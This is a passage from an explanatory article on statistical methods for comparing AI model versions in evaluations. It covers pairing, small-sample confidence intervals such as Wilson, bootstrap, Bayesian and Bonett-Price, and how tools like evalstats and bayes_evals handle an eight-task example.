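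For a single comparison, the ratio is the square of the z-score divided by 7.85, so it adds no information to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. The ratio also sets a stricter standard than significance. Two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. One standard test gave p = 0.049 and another gave p = 0.054, but the ratio was only about one half.

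The ratio is more useful for planning. With 50 unpaired samples per version on each of eight tasks and a target of ten points, the ratio is 0.14 for each task and 1.13 for the average. The developer therefore knows before running the evaluation that she can report the average but not the individual tasks.

Kotawala also found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 in the set of 40. The paper presents this as an advantage over Miller's formula, which it mistakenly calls unpaired. The $\omega^2$ in Miller's formula already includes the covariance between the two models, so the 2.15 measures the benefit of pairing, which Miller also recommends, over not pairing.

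According to the paper, if a calculator's sample size covers the variance of only one group, a user who multiplies it by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing can end up with half the number she needs. She can check the calculator before relying on it by entering rates of 30% and 40%. The usual formula for two independent groups gives about 355 samples per group, so a result of about 178 means the calculator is comparing one group with a fixed rate.

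### Which intervals work with small samples

Miller builds confidence intervals by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against relying on the theorem with small samples, a warning Wang repeats. The paper points out that small sets are common in demanding evaluations because good questions are expensive. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions.

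The problem is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model fails all 20 questions, its estimated standard error is zero, and the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ samples, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For zero out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. For six out of 20, it runs from 15% to 52%, compared with 10% to 50% by the usual formula.

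Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods of calculating intervals on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets of each size for every rate, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. *Bootstrap* intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95%.

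Clustered standard errors also failed with small samples. In those simulations, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Clustered errors are reasonable for the 588 passages in DROP, but a developer with eight tasks has too few for them to account reliably for variation between tasks.

The main simulations gave the Bayesian methods an advantage. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. When the distribution and the prior differed, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was less reliable, but generally no lower than that of the usual formula.

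Arawjo ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, using synthetic data and samples from real benchmarks. The results support using the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and they support the warning against bootstrap intervals. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap reached it on other kinds of scores, but its intervals were wider than necessary with larger samples.

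The two sets of simulations support different intervals for a paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, while Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price formula, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the data before applying something close to the usual calculation. In Arawjo's tests, the formula had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster, and the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's comparison is more relevant here because Bowyer and colleagues did not test the Bonett-Price formula in their main paired experiment.

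For most purposes, the choice between these intervals matters less than pairing and grouping. An interval with 92.5% coverage is roughly 9% narrower than it should be, while ignoring groups made the DROP interval about a third of its proper width. The small-sample methods matter most with 20 or 30 samples, or when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In the eight-task example, they would noticeably change the intervals for single tasks but hardly change the pooled interval from 160 samples per version.

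### How often papers report any statistics

Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to Arawjo, who cites *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues. This is a generous measure of good practice, since a paper can report a standard error and still calculate it wrongly. The figure covers only papers about benchmarks, so it does not show how often evaluators in general argue from the direction of effects.

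Evaluation software may be part of the reason. Arawjo writes that two commercial tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty as of September 2026. Neither did Arawjo's earlier tool ChainForge, which drew bar charts without error bars.

### What the tools do with the eight tasks

Suppose the developer runs 20 samples per version on each task. The old version succeeds in 48 of its 160 attempts and the new one in 64 of 160, and the new version is ahead on six tasks and behind on two. The table shows the results of several analyses. The t-test row applies if the differences on the eight tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points, about what chance alone would produce. The last row applies if both versions answered the same 160 questions, with 27 wins and 11 losses for the new version.

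| Analysis | Average gain in points (95% interval) | Evidence of an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test on eight tasks | None | p = 0.29 |
| Average of the eight differences | 10 (−0.4 to 20.4) | p = 0.06 |
| t-test on the eight differences | 10 (−3 to 23) | p = 0.10 |
| Bayesian comparison of the totals | 10 (−0.4 to 20) | 97% probability |
| Paired comparison of 160 questions | 10 (2 to 17) | p = 0.009 |

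*Inspect* is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Miller reported in 2024 that its built-in function for standard errors used the central limit theorem correctly. For this example, a function of that kind gives 16 separate success rates, each with a standard error of about 10 or 11 points. It assumes that samples are independent, and it does not compare the versions, but the developer can do the rest on a pocket calculator:

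1. Subtract the old version's rate from the new one's on each task.
2. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives the standard error of the difference, about 15 points.
3. Average the eight differences.
4. Square the eight standard errors from step 2, add them, take the square root and divide by eight. This gives the standard error of the average, about 5.3 points.

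The second row of the table shows the result. This method requires separate samples for the two versions. If both versions answered the same questions, the interval would usually be too wide, because the method doesn't account for the pairing.

*bayes_evals* is a small Python library from Bowyer and colleagues. To compare two versions, their method starts with a uniform prior for each success rate, so $S$ successes in $N$ attempts give a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ posterior. A few lines of code draw 2,000 pairs of rates from the two posteriors and use the differences to compute an interval. The share of pairs in which the new version has the higher rate estimates the probability that it is better. The fourth row shows the result for the totals.

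Using totals ignores which task each sample came from, which is safe only if both versions have the same number of samples on each task. If the new version had more samples on the easy tasks, it could have a higher total without being better on any task. The paper also describes a statistical model for grouped data, in which each task has its own success rate and the data determine how much those rates vary. The paper's example estimates one AI model's overall score, so the developer would have to extend the method to compare two versions.

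A hierarchical model like the one used in the laboratory trial does this directly, and the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES package fits such models to evaluation results. The model would estimate the average gain and a partially pooled gain for each task, but with only eight tasks, these estimates could depend heavily on the prior for how much the gains vary.

*evalstats*, Arawjo's package, is the most automatic of these tools. The developer gives it a spreadsheet with one row per result, and a single function chooses the interval and test based on the data type and sample size. It reports nothing for fewer than 15 items, because Arawjo found that false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. The separate prompts in the first example of this kind had ten samples each, so *evalstats* would not have reported results for them.

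The output depends on how she describes the data. If she names only the version as a factor, evalstats compares the two versions over all 160 questions, treating the questions as independent regardless of task. The last row of the table shows the results from the methods it recommends for paired pass-or-fail data.

If she names both version and task as factors, evalstats compares every combination with every other. Two versions and eight tasks make 16 combinations and 120 comparisons, only eight of which are between the old and new versions on the same task. The package widens its intervals to allow for all 120. That is sensible for choosing the best combination of model and prompt, but it is the wrong analysis for estimating the average effect of one change. If she averages the results within each task first, to treat tasks as the unit of analysis, she has eight items and evalstats reports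 nothing.

Arawjo's own demonstration shows how cautious evalstats is. A fictional student compares eight prompts for sorting support tickets, using real results from a small model. With 20 tickets, choosing the prompt with the highest score gives the wrong one 43% of the time. At least one of the bootstrap intervals for the 28 pairs of prompts misses the true difference about 90% of the time, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. With evalstats this happens 0.6% of the time, but the package can rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, it rules out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

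Kotawala's package, *llm-power*, checks whether a benchmark is large enough to compare two given models. It would mark each of the eight tasks as too small to detect a ten-point effect.

### Is pooling still too hard?

Difficulty is no longer a good reason to report only how many differences go in each direction. A developer who has recorded the signs of eight differences has already calculated the differences, and averaging them takes four steps of arithmetic. A paired test needs only the count of wins and losses. A hierarchical model takes more skill, but the developer does not need one to report an average with an interval.

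The tools leave several harder decisions to her. One is whether her claim is about these eight tasks or about tasks in general, since the two can need different analyses of the same spreadsheet. This is why the second and third rows of the table differ, and evalstats produces neither row by default. For eight tasks, the t-test is easy to run in any spreadsheet program, but it assumes that the tasks are something like a random sample.

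The researcher must record how the results are related, because a column of scores does not show that five conditions used the same baseline runs or that 50 answers came from ten questions. If every answer gets a new identifier in the spreadsheet, software will treat the answers as independent and return an interval that is too narrow.

As of September 2026, evalstats can correct for a biased LLM judge only when the data have a single factor, at least 50 items and no repeated runs. The developer would have to give up either the correction or the repeated runs. Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for differences between separate samples, the design used in most of the eight-task example.

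No software package can detect that a researcher ran 20 tasks and entered only the eight that looked promising. Arawjo's simulations, like the others, start from a complete set of results.
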